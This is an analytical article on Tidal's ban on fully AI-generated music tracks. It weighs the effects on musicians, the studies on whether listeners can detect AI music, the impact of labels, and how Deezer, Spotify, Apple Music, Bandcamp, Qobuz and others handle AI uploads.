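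For a list drawn at random from the whole catalogue, which is 6.3% AI-generated, the factor is only about 1.07, so any crowding falls mostly on new music.

Editors and software don't fill real lists at random, however, and the lack of plays suggests that they rarely chose AI tracks. If Tidal had recommended a track to thousands of people, somebody would almost certainly have played it in three months, if only by letting a playlist run. But people scroll past most search results, so tracks that nobody plays could still get in the way there.

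The summer policy may partly explain why AI tracks got so few plays. Tidal had introduced both the badge and the blocking setting before the three months began, so some subscribers would have blocked the tracks, and others may have seen the badge and skipped them. If so, AI music may have taken more attention from human musicians in the spring, which would support Tidal's complaint. But it would also mean that the milder measures had already dealt with much of the problem, so deleting the tracks would achieve less.

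Most of the available evidence about recommendations comes from Spotify. Landymore calls AI tracks in Spotify's discovery pages a persistent problem, and reports that in October the company stopped recommending more than 50 million songs that it considered AI-generated spam, but did not delete them. Tidal could have used its labels to keep AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists for every subscriber, as Deezer does, according to The Next Web (2026).

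Deletion goes further than the blocking setting in search and on artists' pages. On its help page, Tidal didn't say whether the setting also hid AI tracks from search results, and it has published no evidence about how often they appear there or how high they rank.

Even without AI tracks, Tidal will receive more than 100,000 new songs on an average day. Playing ten seconds of each would take about 294 hours, compared with about 517 hours if the AI tracks stayed. Unknown musicians will still depend on editors, recommendations or word of mouth to be heard.

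### Impersonation

Tidal's automatic tools had removed more than 65,000 tracks for suspected impersonation before the ban, according to Houghton. Stereogum reports 60,000, which is probably the same count rounded down.

The number of tracks Tidal removed for impersonation is smaller than a single day's deliveries of AI music. For each track removed, about 415 AI-labeled tracks remain in the catalogue. If the check on names works reasonably well, the vast majority of the tracks Tidal is about to delete don't use a real artist's name. Tidal said impersonation had "only increased in scale", but gave no earlier count.

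Even a few fakes can cause trouble for the artists they copy. Futurism, the site that published Landymore's article, has also reported that an AI song appeared on the Spotify page of a Bon Iver side project, where fans could easily take it for a new release. It also reported that after the Australian band King Gizzard took its music off Spotify in protest, AI knockoffs appeared there, so fans who searched for the band could find the knockoffs but none of the songs they imitated.

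The ban gives Tidal a simpler way to remove fakes like these. To act against impersonation, it has to work out whom a track is copying, which is difficult if the uploader has misspelled the name. Under the ban, it only has to determine that the whole recording is synthetic. It can also refuse the track at delivery, before fans find it, whereas a label leaves the fake song on the real artist's page.

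GeekRadar notes that a human-made recording can also carry the wrong artist's name. If someone releases their own singing under a famous singer's name, the detector will correctly classify the track as not AI-generated. Tidal will still need to check names, and it could also let artists correct their own pages. GeekRadar describes a Spotify tool for fixing misplaced releases, which would work whether or not the recording was AI-generated.

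Tidal's ban wouldn't apply to a song that copies a singer's voice if people made any part of it. A check on artists' names wouldn't find the song either if the people behind it used their own. *AI-Generated Music* (2026), an article from the law firm CMS, mentions a dispute in which the singer Jorja Smith's record company demanded royalties from a viral hit that had allegedly used her voice without credit. Tidal's June rule against exploiting someone's likeness seems better suited to such a case, but Tidal wrote that rule for "AI-generated music", which it defines as wholly generated. Tidal would probably have to rely on its general terms or on a complaint from the singer.

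### Can listeners hear the difference?

Listeners need labels or a ban mainly because they can't easily recognize AI music themselves. In late 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer and found that 97% couldn't distinguish AI-generated songs from human-made ones, according to The Express Tribune's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025).

That doesn't mean that 97% of their answers were wrong. As O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, explains, participants heard three tracks, and anyone who misjudged even one of them counted among the 97%. A person who tossed a coin for each track would fail this test 87.5% of the time:

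1 − (½ × ½ × ½) = 0.875

The participants did worse than chance. O'Brien also tested 10 people, who were right only 43% of the time.

The blind test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) gave a similar result. Listeners heard one human-made and one AI-generated song. When the researchers paired the songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing at telling them apart. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of work by independent artists, which predates Suno.

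Listeners can also be confidently wrong about whether music is AI-generated. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), about 80% of participants mistook the human-made calm music for AI, and about 77% mistook the AI version for human work. Of the 34 people who preferred the AI version, 32 thought a person had composed it. The experiment seems to have used only one calm song of each kind, so it can't show that people usually make these mistakes with calm music.

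Tidal therefore has good reason not to rely on listeners to recognize AI-generated music by ear. Their reports of suspected AI tracks that its detector didn't flag won't help much either, since many of those songs will turn out to be human-made. But a label solves this problem as well as removal does, provided that people notice it and the detector is right.

### What an AI label does to the experience

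Experiments have had mixed results on whether people enjoy music less when they know AI made it. Friedrichsen and colleagues ran two in 2024. In the first, which used electronic dance music, telling listeners that a song was AI-generated didn't lower their ratings. In the second, which added pop, participants rated the AI songs above the human-made ones. But disclosure reduced their desire to hear the AI songs again and the amount they would pay to listen. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect.

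*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which genre also mattered. Listeners liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when told AI had composed them, but being told this didn't consistently make them like electronic music less. Perhaps they mind AI less in electronic music because they already expect machines to be involved.

Other researchers found no penalty from AI labels. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in Singapore in which every pop song was AI-generated but some were labeled as the work of a human composer. Participants reported more happiness, interest and awe when the label said AI. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared three groups totaling 178 people. Average liking was 2.87 for music labeled as AI and 2.89 for unlabeled music, a negligible difference.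 Liking rose to 3.15 when the researchers presented the music as soundtracks, so this flattering description had a larger effect than the AI label.

People may also enjoy an AI song without wanting to admit it. In the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. After listening for a minute, they rated the same AI-generated song equally highly whether it was labeled AI or human-made. Yet they were 15% to 25% less willing to endorse AI music, for example by sharing it. A label could therefore slow a song's spread even among people who like it.

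The psychologists Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, came closer to measuring authenticity. They asked 300 American adults whether they imagined a story while listening to short piano pieces, four by human composers, including Mozart and Beethoven, and four by AI software. Each piece was labeled "Human" or "AI", regardless of who had composed it. On average, participants imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labeled human and 50% of those labeled AI. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the music made no clear difference.

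Participants also thought the pieces with an AI label expressed less intention, which may explain the gap. *Moral echoes*, another recent paper, describes music as drawing on the same empathy people use with one another. Listeners who hear a sad song partly as an expression of someone's sadness lose something when they learn that nobody felt it.

These results support Tidal's view that authenticity matters, but they also reveal a problem with the ban. Boles observes that Tidal is now selling "a catalogue promise" instead of a label. Subscribers will reasonably assume that people made all the music there, and that assumption will benefit both the AI tracks that Tidal's detector misses and the 99% AI-generated tracks that Tidal allows.

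These experiments measured ratings, imagined stories and willingness to pay, not plays on a streaming service. Tidal could test the effect of labels on listening more directly by comparing plays of the same tracks before and after it labeled them, allowing for the usual decline as songs age.

A badge also doesn't help someone who isn't looking at the screen. People who play music in the car or the kitchen may hear a labeled AI track without knowing it, unless they have found and turned on the blocking setting. The ban protects them automatically. Tidal could have achieved nearly the same thing by blocking AI music by default and letting subscribers turn it back on.

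### What listeners asked for

In the Deezer and Ipsos survey, four in five people wanted clear labels on AI music, according to Newser's *People Can't Tell if Their Music Is Made by AI*. BusinessWorld reports that 73% wanted to know when a service recommended an AI-generated track, 45% wanted a way to filter such music out, and 40% said they would skip it. Tidal's labels and blocking setting met all of these requests by August. None of these figures measures how many people wanted services to remove AI music for everyone.

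Other surveys confirm that many people dislike the idea of AI music. Conjointly's *Nearly half of Australians would enjoy a song less* (2026) reports that 46% of 1,351 Australian adults surveyed in March 2026 said they would enjoy a song less if they learned that AI had helped make it, while 10% said they would enjoy it more. The share who would enjoy it less was higher among people under 30, at 52%.

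Listeners may be turning against AI music. In surveys by the research company Luminate, net interest in AI music (the share of people interested minus the share uninterested) fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, according to Michigan Public. WRVO (2026) reported that about a third of people were indifferent. RouteNote's *Are listeners ready for AI music* reports that 24% of Luminate's American respondents were comfortable with AI creating an original song and 45% were uncomfortable.

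Tidal's decision to keep accepting AI-assisted music also fits the results of a survey by the consulting firm Bain. According to Music AI's *Bain Report Finds Most Listeners Don't Want Purely AI Music*, 62% of American listeners resisted music made entirely by AI, but people were much more open to artists using it for help with ideas, lyrics or the sound of an instrument.

The survey answers probably overstate how many people would avoid AI music in practice. In the Dayton research, the preference for human-made music disappeared within a minute of listening. But the surveys covered the general public, and Tidal's subscribers may feel more strongly, as their complaints to the company suggest.

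### People who lose by the ban

Boles argues that subscribers lose almost nothing when Tidal deletes unplayed tracks, and that the harder question is the 4% that have been played, about 1.1 million tracks. GeekRadar points out that listeners who seek out one of those tracks will no longer be able to play it, and that Tidal hasn't said how many people do this.

Most of the loss may fall on the fans of a few acts. The Verge's *AI music is flooding streaming services but who wants it* quotes Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's research director, as saying that genuine listening to AI music is "still very concentrated on a few viral tracks". Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" topped a Billboard country chart in late 2025, and The Velvet Sundown had more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine*. Some of these listeners presumably didn't know the music was AI-generated,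 and some may have stopped when they found out. Those who kept listening after learning this made the kind of informed choice that Tidal defended in June.

The ban also affects many people who make music this way. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) puts the users of Suno and Udio in the hundreds of thousands, although many never release anything. When Tidal announced its June policy, one reader of Zinstrel objected to classifying music by the tools used to make it, and compared this to banning anything made with a synthesizer. The comparison is only partly fair, because a musician using a synthesizer still chooses the notes, whereas Suno can supply both the notes and the sound.

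Dan Melnick, Bandcamp's general manager, takes the opposite view. In remarks quoted by CMS, he compared people who type a prompt and call themselves musicians to someone who drives 26.2 miles and claims to be a marathon runner. The comparison is fair for someone who releases Suno's first attempt unchanged, but it poorly describes the Zinstrel reader who spends up to a month on a track. It also concerns who deserves credit, which may not matter to a person who just wants to hear the song.

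That second reader accused Tidal of profiting from the attention AI music attracted while refusing to let fans pay its makers. The ban resolves the first half of the complaint, since Tidal can't profit from music it doesn't carry, but it leaves the makers worse off because they lose their audience on Tidal as well as the money. They can still use other services, including some built for AI music, such as the marketplace that ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, opened in March.

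Removal is hardest to justify on Tidal Upload. Someone who used it to share three Suno songs with friends couldn't earn money from them there even before the ban. If the songs had an AI label and didn't copy anyone, they took no money from human musicians and deceived nobody. They might have cluttered search results occasionally, but Tidal could have hidden them there and let the friends play them from a link.

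## Why have other services with the same uploads chosen differently?

Tidal's rivals receive much of the same AI music from the same distributors, but by early December 2026 none of the largest had announced a ban like Tidal's. The table compares how eight services treat a fully AI-generated track. Deezer and Spotify have published detailed statements, while the entries for the other rivals come mostly from Giella and The Fader. A dash means those reports mention no specific rule.

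| Service | Label it? | Recommend it? | Pay royalties? | Remove it? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal, from 9 December | Not needed | No | No | Yes | Artists' pay and authenticity |
| Deezer | Yes, using its own detector | No | Yes, except on fraudulent streams | If used for fraud or unplayed for six months | Transparency and choice |
| Spotify | If the artist discloses it; separate badge for AI personas | Yes, unless it is slop, spam or by an AI persona | Yes, under its normal rules | If it breaks rules on spam or impersonation | Artists should decide how to use AI |
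| Apple Music | Yes | – | – | – | Transparency |
| YouTube Music | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| SoundCloud | No, as of June | – | Yes, as of June | – | Artists should shape the policy |
| Qobuz | Yes, using a detector | No | – | Reports conflict | – |
| Bandcamp | Not needed | No | No | Yes, even if only a substantial part is AI | Music is about the process as well as the result |

### Deezer

Deezer allows AI music, even though AI tracks have made up more than half of its deliveries on peak days. It labels the tracks, keeps them out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and pays for streams that it doesn't judge fraudulent. Volume alone therefore doesn't force a service to ban AI music, since Deezer has had at least as much reason as Tidal to do so on that basis.

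In Wendel's October press release for Deezer, chief executive Alexis Lanternier said Deezer believed in a future "based on transparency and choice". The company also thinks it has dealt with most of the financial harm. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) calls the effect on human artists' royalties "minimal", because AI music gets only 1% to 3% of streams and Deezer pays nothing for the large majority of those streams, which it considers fraudulent. If genuine plays of AI tracks are 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, they would take roughly $1,500 to $4,500 from a $1,000,000 royalty pool.

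Lanternier had another reason for not following Tidal on royalties. He told Reuters that paying AI music differently would require a "massive change" in how his company pays for music, according to LexisNexis. Tidal's royalty rule took effect about two weeks after Tidal announced it, though Tidal may have prepared for much longer.

In July, Deezer promised to take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months. On Tidal, 96% of tracks labeled as AI-generated had gone three months without a play. If people play AI music as rarely on Deezer, the six-month rule will eventually remove most of the tracks that a ban would.

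The two policies still differ in how they treat new tracks and tracks with a few listeners. At 90,000 deliveries a day, Deezer would receive about 16 million AI tracks every six months, and most could stay at least that long. After that, an occasional play would presumably be enough to prevent a track's removal. Someone who shares a Suno song with three friends could therefore keep it on Deezer, whereas Tidal will delete it.

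Deezer has not ruled out going further. In both its July and October statements, it said that removing AI music or withholding its royalties would need "careful consideration". Deezer had already announced the deletion of fraudulent and unplayed tracks, so it was presumably referring to a general rule like Tidal's.

For now, Deezer plans to let listeners hide fully AI-generated tracks, albums and the artists behind them from search results, using a switch it will add before the end of 2026. Deezer already keeps AI music out of everyone's recommendations, so subscribers who turn on the switch should rarely come across AI music that the detector has caught. That is close to what Tidal's subscribers will get from the ban, but other Deezer users will still be able to find the songs.

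Deezer's approach also does less damage when the detector is wrong. A song mislabeled as AI-generated loses recommendations, but fans can still search for it and its genuine streams still earn money. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. Ircam Amplify gives an upper limit of one in 5,000 for Tidal's.

To reduce mistakes further, Deezer labels whole albums instead of individual tracks. This should help when the detector flags one song on a ten-song album. But Deezer has found 42 million AI tracks and labeled about 14 million albums, or roughly three tracks per album. Although the two counts cover slightly different periods, many of these "albums" must be singles, which have no other songs to check.

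Deezer also has a business interest in AI detection. It has licensed its detector to other companies since January, and Billboard uses it to identify AI-generated songs in its charts. But that isn't obviously a reason to prefer labels to a ban, since Tidal's ban needs a detector too.

### Spotify

Spotify believes artists should control whether and how they use AI. Moderelli (2025), in *Spotify Targets AI “Slop” and Embraces AI Music in New Policy*, reported that the company left those creative decisions to them. Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* prohibits cloning a singer's voice without permission, but if singers want to license their voices to AI projects, "that's their choice to make".

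Spotify therefore mainly polices how people use AI. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, describes the approach as "anti-fraud rather than anti-AI" and notes that Spotify pays standard royalties on legitimate streams. Deezer's numbers give some support to this approach. Fraud accounted for 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025. Even if AI music now makes up 3% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, it accounts for only about a third of that fraud:

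0.03 × 0.85 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 32%

The rest would involve other music, which a ban on AI tracks wouldn't touch.

News reports have made Spotify's removal of 75 million tracks sound more like a purge of AI music than it was. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, and Giella both treat the deleted tracks as AI-generated. Spotify's stated reason, as Paul quotes it, was "serious or repeated violations of our rules". People can break those rules without AI, for example by uploading duplicates or artificially short tracks.

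The 75 million may also be an old count that Spotify has been repeating for a year. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out that Spotify did not say in October what period the number covered, and had already reported more than 75 million removals in September 2025. Sam Duboff, a Spotify marketing and policy director, gave the same figure in July, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026).

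The 50 million tracks that Spotify kept out of recommendations in 2026 are a separate group, and many are still in the catalogue. Spotify says it looked at what listeners skipped, ignored or said they didn't want to hear, and found that these tracks were consistently slop or spam. Its filter combines listeners' behavior with upload patterns, metadata and the results of several outside AI detectors. A fully AI-generated song that people finish and play again could therefore still be recommended to other listeners, unless its artist is an "AI Persona".

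Spotify introduced that badge in September for artist profiles that appear to show a realistic, AI-generated person. By default, Spotify doesn't recommend music from these profiles, though listeners who follow one may still see it. Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made". A human singer who uses an AI-generated face might therefore get one, but a real person who releases unchanged Suno songs under their own name and photograph would not. A profile that shows a cartoon robot might not get one either, because Spotify looks for photorealistic identities.

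Artists can declare themselves AI personas, and Spotify's reviewers also check profiles, starting with those that have reached a certain audience size. Artists can appeal. EconoTimes reports that Spotify has badged thousands of profiles.

Spotify also verifies human artists. It has approved more than 300,000, and says these include over 99% of the artists that listeners actively search for. Checking that many artists is much less work than judging nearly 200,000 new tracks a day. But verification does less for a musician who has just released a first single, because nobody is searching for them yet.

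For information about the music itself, Spotify relies on artists to disclose their use of AI through a distributor or record company. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new 'AI Persona' badge* dates these AI credits to April. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of them a day, but they include partial uses of AI, so the number doesn't measure how many people admit to releasing fully AI-generated tracks.

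Spotify has said that it treats AI music differently from Deezer because no clear legal definition separates AI music from human work, according to Telegraph.ng's *Streaming platform Deezer starts flagging AI-generated music*. Duboff said in July that the line was getting harder to draw. This is a good reason to be careful with songs that mix human and AI performances, but a weaker reason to leave wholly synthetic tracks unlabeled, since Tidal and Deezer have both defined that category and looked for it.

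Spotify also has a commercial reason not to ban AI music. It is preparing a tool that will let subscribers make AI remixes and covers of licensed songs, and Hypebot reported in October that artists at Believe and TuneCore could opt in. Spotify would find it awkward to sell this tool while banning AI-generated recordings. It could still distinguish licensed remixes from mass uploads, and its existing policy does roughly that.

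### Apple Music, YouTube Music and SoundCloud

Apple Music introduced "transparency tags" in March for AI-generated audio, compositions, artwork and video. The tags rely on the people supplying the music to disclose their use of AI. In August, Apple Music was adding labels for music in which AI had played a material role, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. That category seems much broader than Tidal's and would probably include a human band with an AI lead singer, whose music Tidal accepts without a label.

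Apple can apparently count fully AI-generated tracks, since Oliver Schusser has said they make up more than a third of monthly uploads. So a lack of detection software doesn't explain why Apple began by relying on disclosure.

Houghton wrote in October that Apple Music and Amazon Music are stricter and require legal proof that a generator's training data was used with consent. This is hard to reconcile with Schusser's figure, because if Suno made most of those uploads, few could pass such a test. Giella reports no such requirement for Apple, and says Amazon has no explicit AI music policy beyond its systems against deception, spam and impersonation.

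YouTube requires people to disclose AI in anything they upload. In *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, McNeal (2026) reported in October that YouTube Music had recently added AI labels, and welcomed them as a step toward transparency. According to Landymore, YouTube and Spotify both treat AI slop much like any other spam.

SoundCloud was among the most permissive services in June, when The Fader found that it neither tagged nor demonetized AI tracks. It also offers AI tools for making music. After a backlash in 2025, it promised not to train AI that copies people's voices or styles unless they opt in. More recently it announced measures against slop, spam, fraud and manipulation. Chief executive Eliah Seton said SoundCloud was holding roundtables so that artists' views would "shape our approach", which suggests the policy isn't finished.

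### Was Tidal first?

Andersen wrote on X, "We are the first DSP to do so" (a DSP is a digital service provider, such as a streaming service). Giella reports the claim as being the first *major* DSP to do so.

Bandcamp announced its ban ten months earlier, in January. The ban covers more music than Tidal's because it applies to anything made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. General manager Dan Melnick said that Bandcamp puts artists first and that music is about the musician's process and lived experience, not just the finished recording. That reasoning would exclude AI songs regardless of their quality.

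Bandcamp calls itself an online record store and music community, according to CMS. People can listen there, but it mainly sells music, and Landymore excludes it from the comparison because it isn't "a proper streamer". Bandcamp had the idea of a ban first, but it appears to rely on people to report and review suspected AI music. Tidal's plan to scan every delivery is a bigger undertaking.

Qobuz is a more serious challenge to Tidal's claim because it is also a subscription service for people who care about sound quality. It published an AI charter in February. The Fader reported in June that Qobuz prohibits music made entirely by AI. But Giella wrote in November that Qobuz labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations, which implies that the music is still available on the service.

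Giella's version is more likely to be right. The Fader itself says that Qobuz's detector tags fully AI-generated tracks in both new releases and the back catalogue, and Qobuz would have little reason to tag tracks it was about to delete. The prohibition may apply to something narrower, such as playlists and articles by Qobuz's own staff. If Qobuz did ban the tracks in February, Tidal could defend its claim only by arguing that it is a major service and Qobuz is not, which would be awkward for a service of Tidal's size.

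Tidal seems to be the first well-known subscription service to announce a complete ban on fully AI-generated tracks, though at least one other online music platform did so earlier.

### How much do people listen to AI music?

Deezer's estimate that AI-generated music makes up 1% to 3% of streams seems fairly typical. In November, Digital Music News, which published Resnikoff's report on the ban, compared disclosures from Deezer, Apple Music, Spotify and the Chinese company Tencent Music and found largely similar levels of listening.

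The share of genuine listening is even smaller. Wu and colleagues estimated that AI tracks earned 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in early 2026. Deezer's figures suggest that genuine plays of AI tracks made up 0.15% to 0.45% of its streams. The two measures differ because Spotify pays nothing on the least-played tracks and some bots may go undetected, but genuine listening to AI music is probably under half a percent of the total on both services.

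Deezer says AI music gets so few streams because it keeps the tracks out of recommendations. Similar numbers at other services make this doubtful. Spotify's numbers are weaker evidence because it also hides many AI tracks. But if Apple Music and Tencent Music have similar shares without hiding AI tracks, most AI music may go unplayed because few people look for it or want it.

The low share of listening can support either policy. Tidal argues that few people will miss the tracks, while Deezer argues that tracks with so few genuine streams hardly affect artists' royalties. A service that wants to avoid controversy could take the same low share as a reason to do nothing.

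### Would a ban cost a larger service more?

Being small doesn't by itself reduce the share of subscribers a service would lose by banning AI-generated music. In 2025, Deezer had 9.7 million subscribers and Spotify had 268 million, according to Telegraph.ng. If one subscriber in 1,000 canceled because of a ban, Deezer would lose 9,700 and Spotify 268,000, which is 0.1% of subscribers in both cases.

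A ban is easier for Tidal in other ways too. It earns no advertising money from plays of AI tracks, and its audiophile customers may be less attached to those tracks than the general public is. It also isn't preparing to sell an AI remix tool, as far as anyone has reported.

Mistakes by the detector would also do more harm at a larger service. Tidal and Spotify receive many of the same tracks, so the same software would wrongly remove a similar number of new songs from each. Spotify has about 31% of the streaming market, so if a musician's income follows market share, a song removed from Spotify would lose about 31% of its streaming income. A song removed from Tidal would lose only 2%, using the invented figure from the earlier example. Spotify therefore has good reason to demand a more accurate detector before it deletes anything.

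A ban by Spotify would also discourage uploads of AI music more than Tidal's does, because uploaders would lose access to a much larger audience.

### Storage costs and brand appeal

Houghton suggests two commercial reasons for the ban: hosting unplayed tracks wastes server space, and Tidal hopes a catalogue made by humans will set it apart. Neither Tidal nor Andersen mentions storage in the statements that Giella, Houghton and Landymore quote.

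The saving is probably modest. A three-minute song at CD quality takes up roughly 30 megabytes without compression. For 27 million tracks, that comes to:

27,000,000 × 30 MB = 810,000 GB

At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about $194,000 a year. Extra copies and higher-quality versions could multiply this several times, and the cost would roughly double after another year of deliveries. Even so, it would be a small expense for a company whose owner paid nearly $300 million for a majority stake.

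The ban also doesn't remove the cost of receiving AI tracks, because Tidal still has to analyze every delivery to decide which ones to refuse. If storage were the main problem, Tidal could have copied Deezer, which announced in April that it had stopped keeping high-resolution versions of AI tracks.

Brand appeal is a more plausible motive. Tidal said it wanted to remain "the best place for artists to share their work", and Andersen predicted that the ban would "resonate with both artists and listeners". Both were expressing hopes about how people will see Tidal, but neither said that it needs the ban to win customers. This motive would fit the timing, since the Luminate surveys reported by Michigan Public found that people were becoming less interested in AI music and disliked fully AI-generated work more than partial uses of AI.

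Tidal's owner, Block, could also benefit if more musicians trust the service. Block runs Square, which processes payments when artists sell downloads to fans through Tidal. A musician who chooses Tidal for its stance on AI may therefore become a Square customer too. This is an inference from Block's business, and Andersen has not said it.

Andersen publicly encouraged Tidal's competitors to ban AI music too, even though a human-made catalogue would no longer set Tidal apart if they did. This is only slight evidence against a purely commercial motive, because asking was easy and the larger services seemed unlikely to agree.

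### Responses to the ban

Giella and Landymore report no response from Suno, the large record companies, artists' groups or rival services. The companies may have been waiting to see whether Tidal could enforce the ban, or may have thought a small competitor's policy wasn't worth answering.

Houghton quoted only one industry figure besides Andersen, Nathalie Birocheau of Ircam Amplify, who said the industry needed a "neutral, independent partner" to assess audio. Her company sells that service, so her support is unsurprising. Houghton called Tidal's policy the clearest standard in music streaming and expected distributors to rush to add mandatory AI checks.

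Record companies have mixed interests. Hypebot reported in October that Universal and Sony had sued DistroKid to reveal the scale of Suno and AI music, so they probably welcome a service that refuses Suno's tracks. But Universal has also settled its copyright case against Udio, and the two companies planned to launch a platform in 2026 that would generate music using licensed recordings. If users could export fully AI-generated songs from that platform, Tidal would refuse those songs even if Universal had permitted them.
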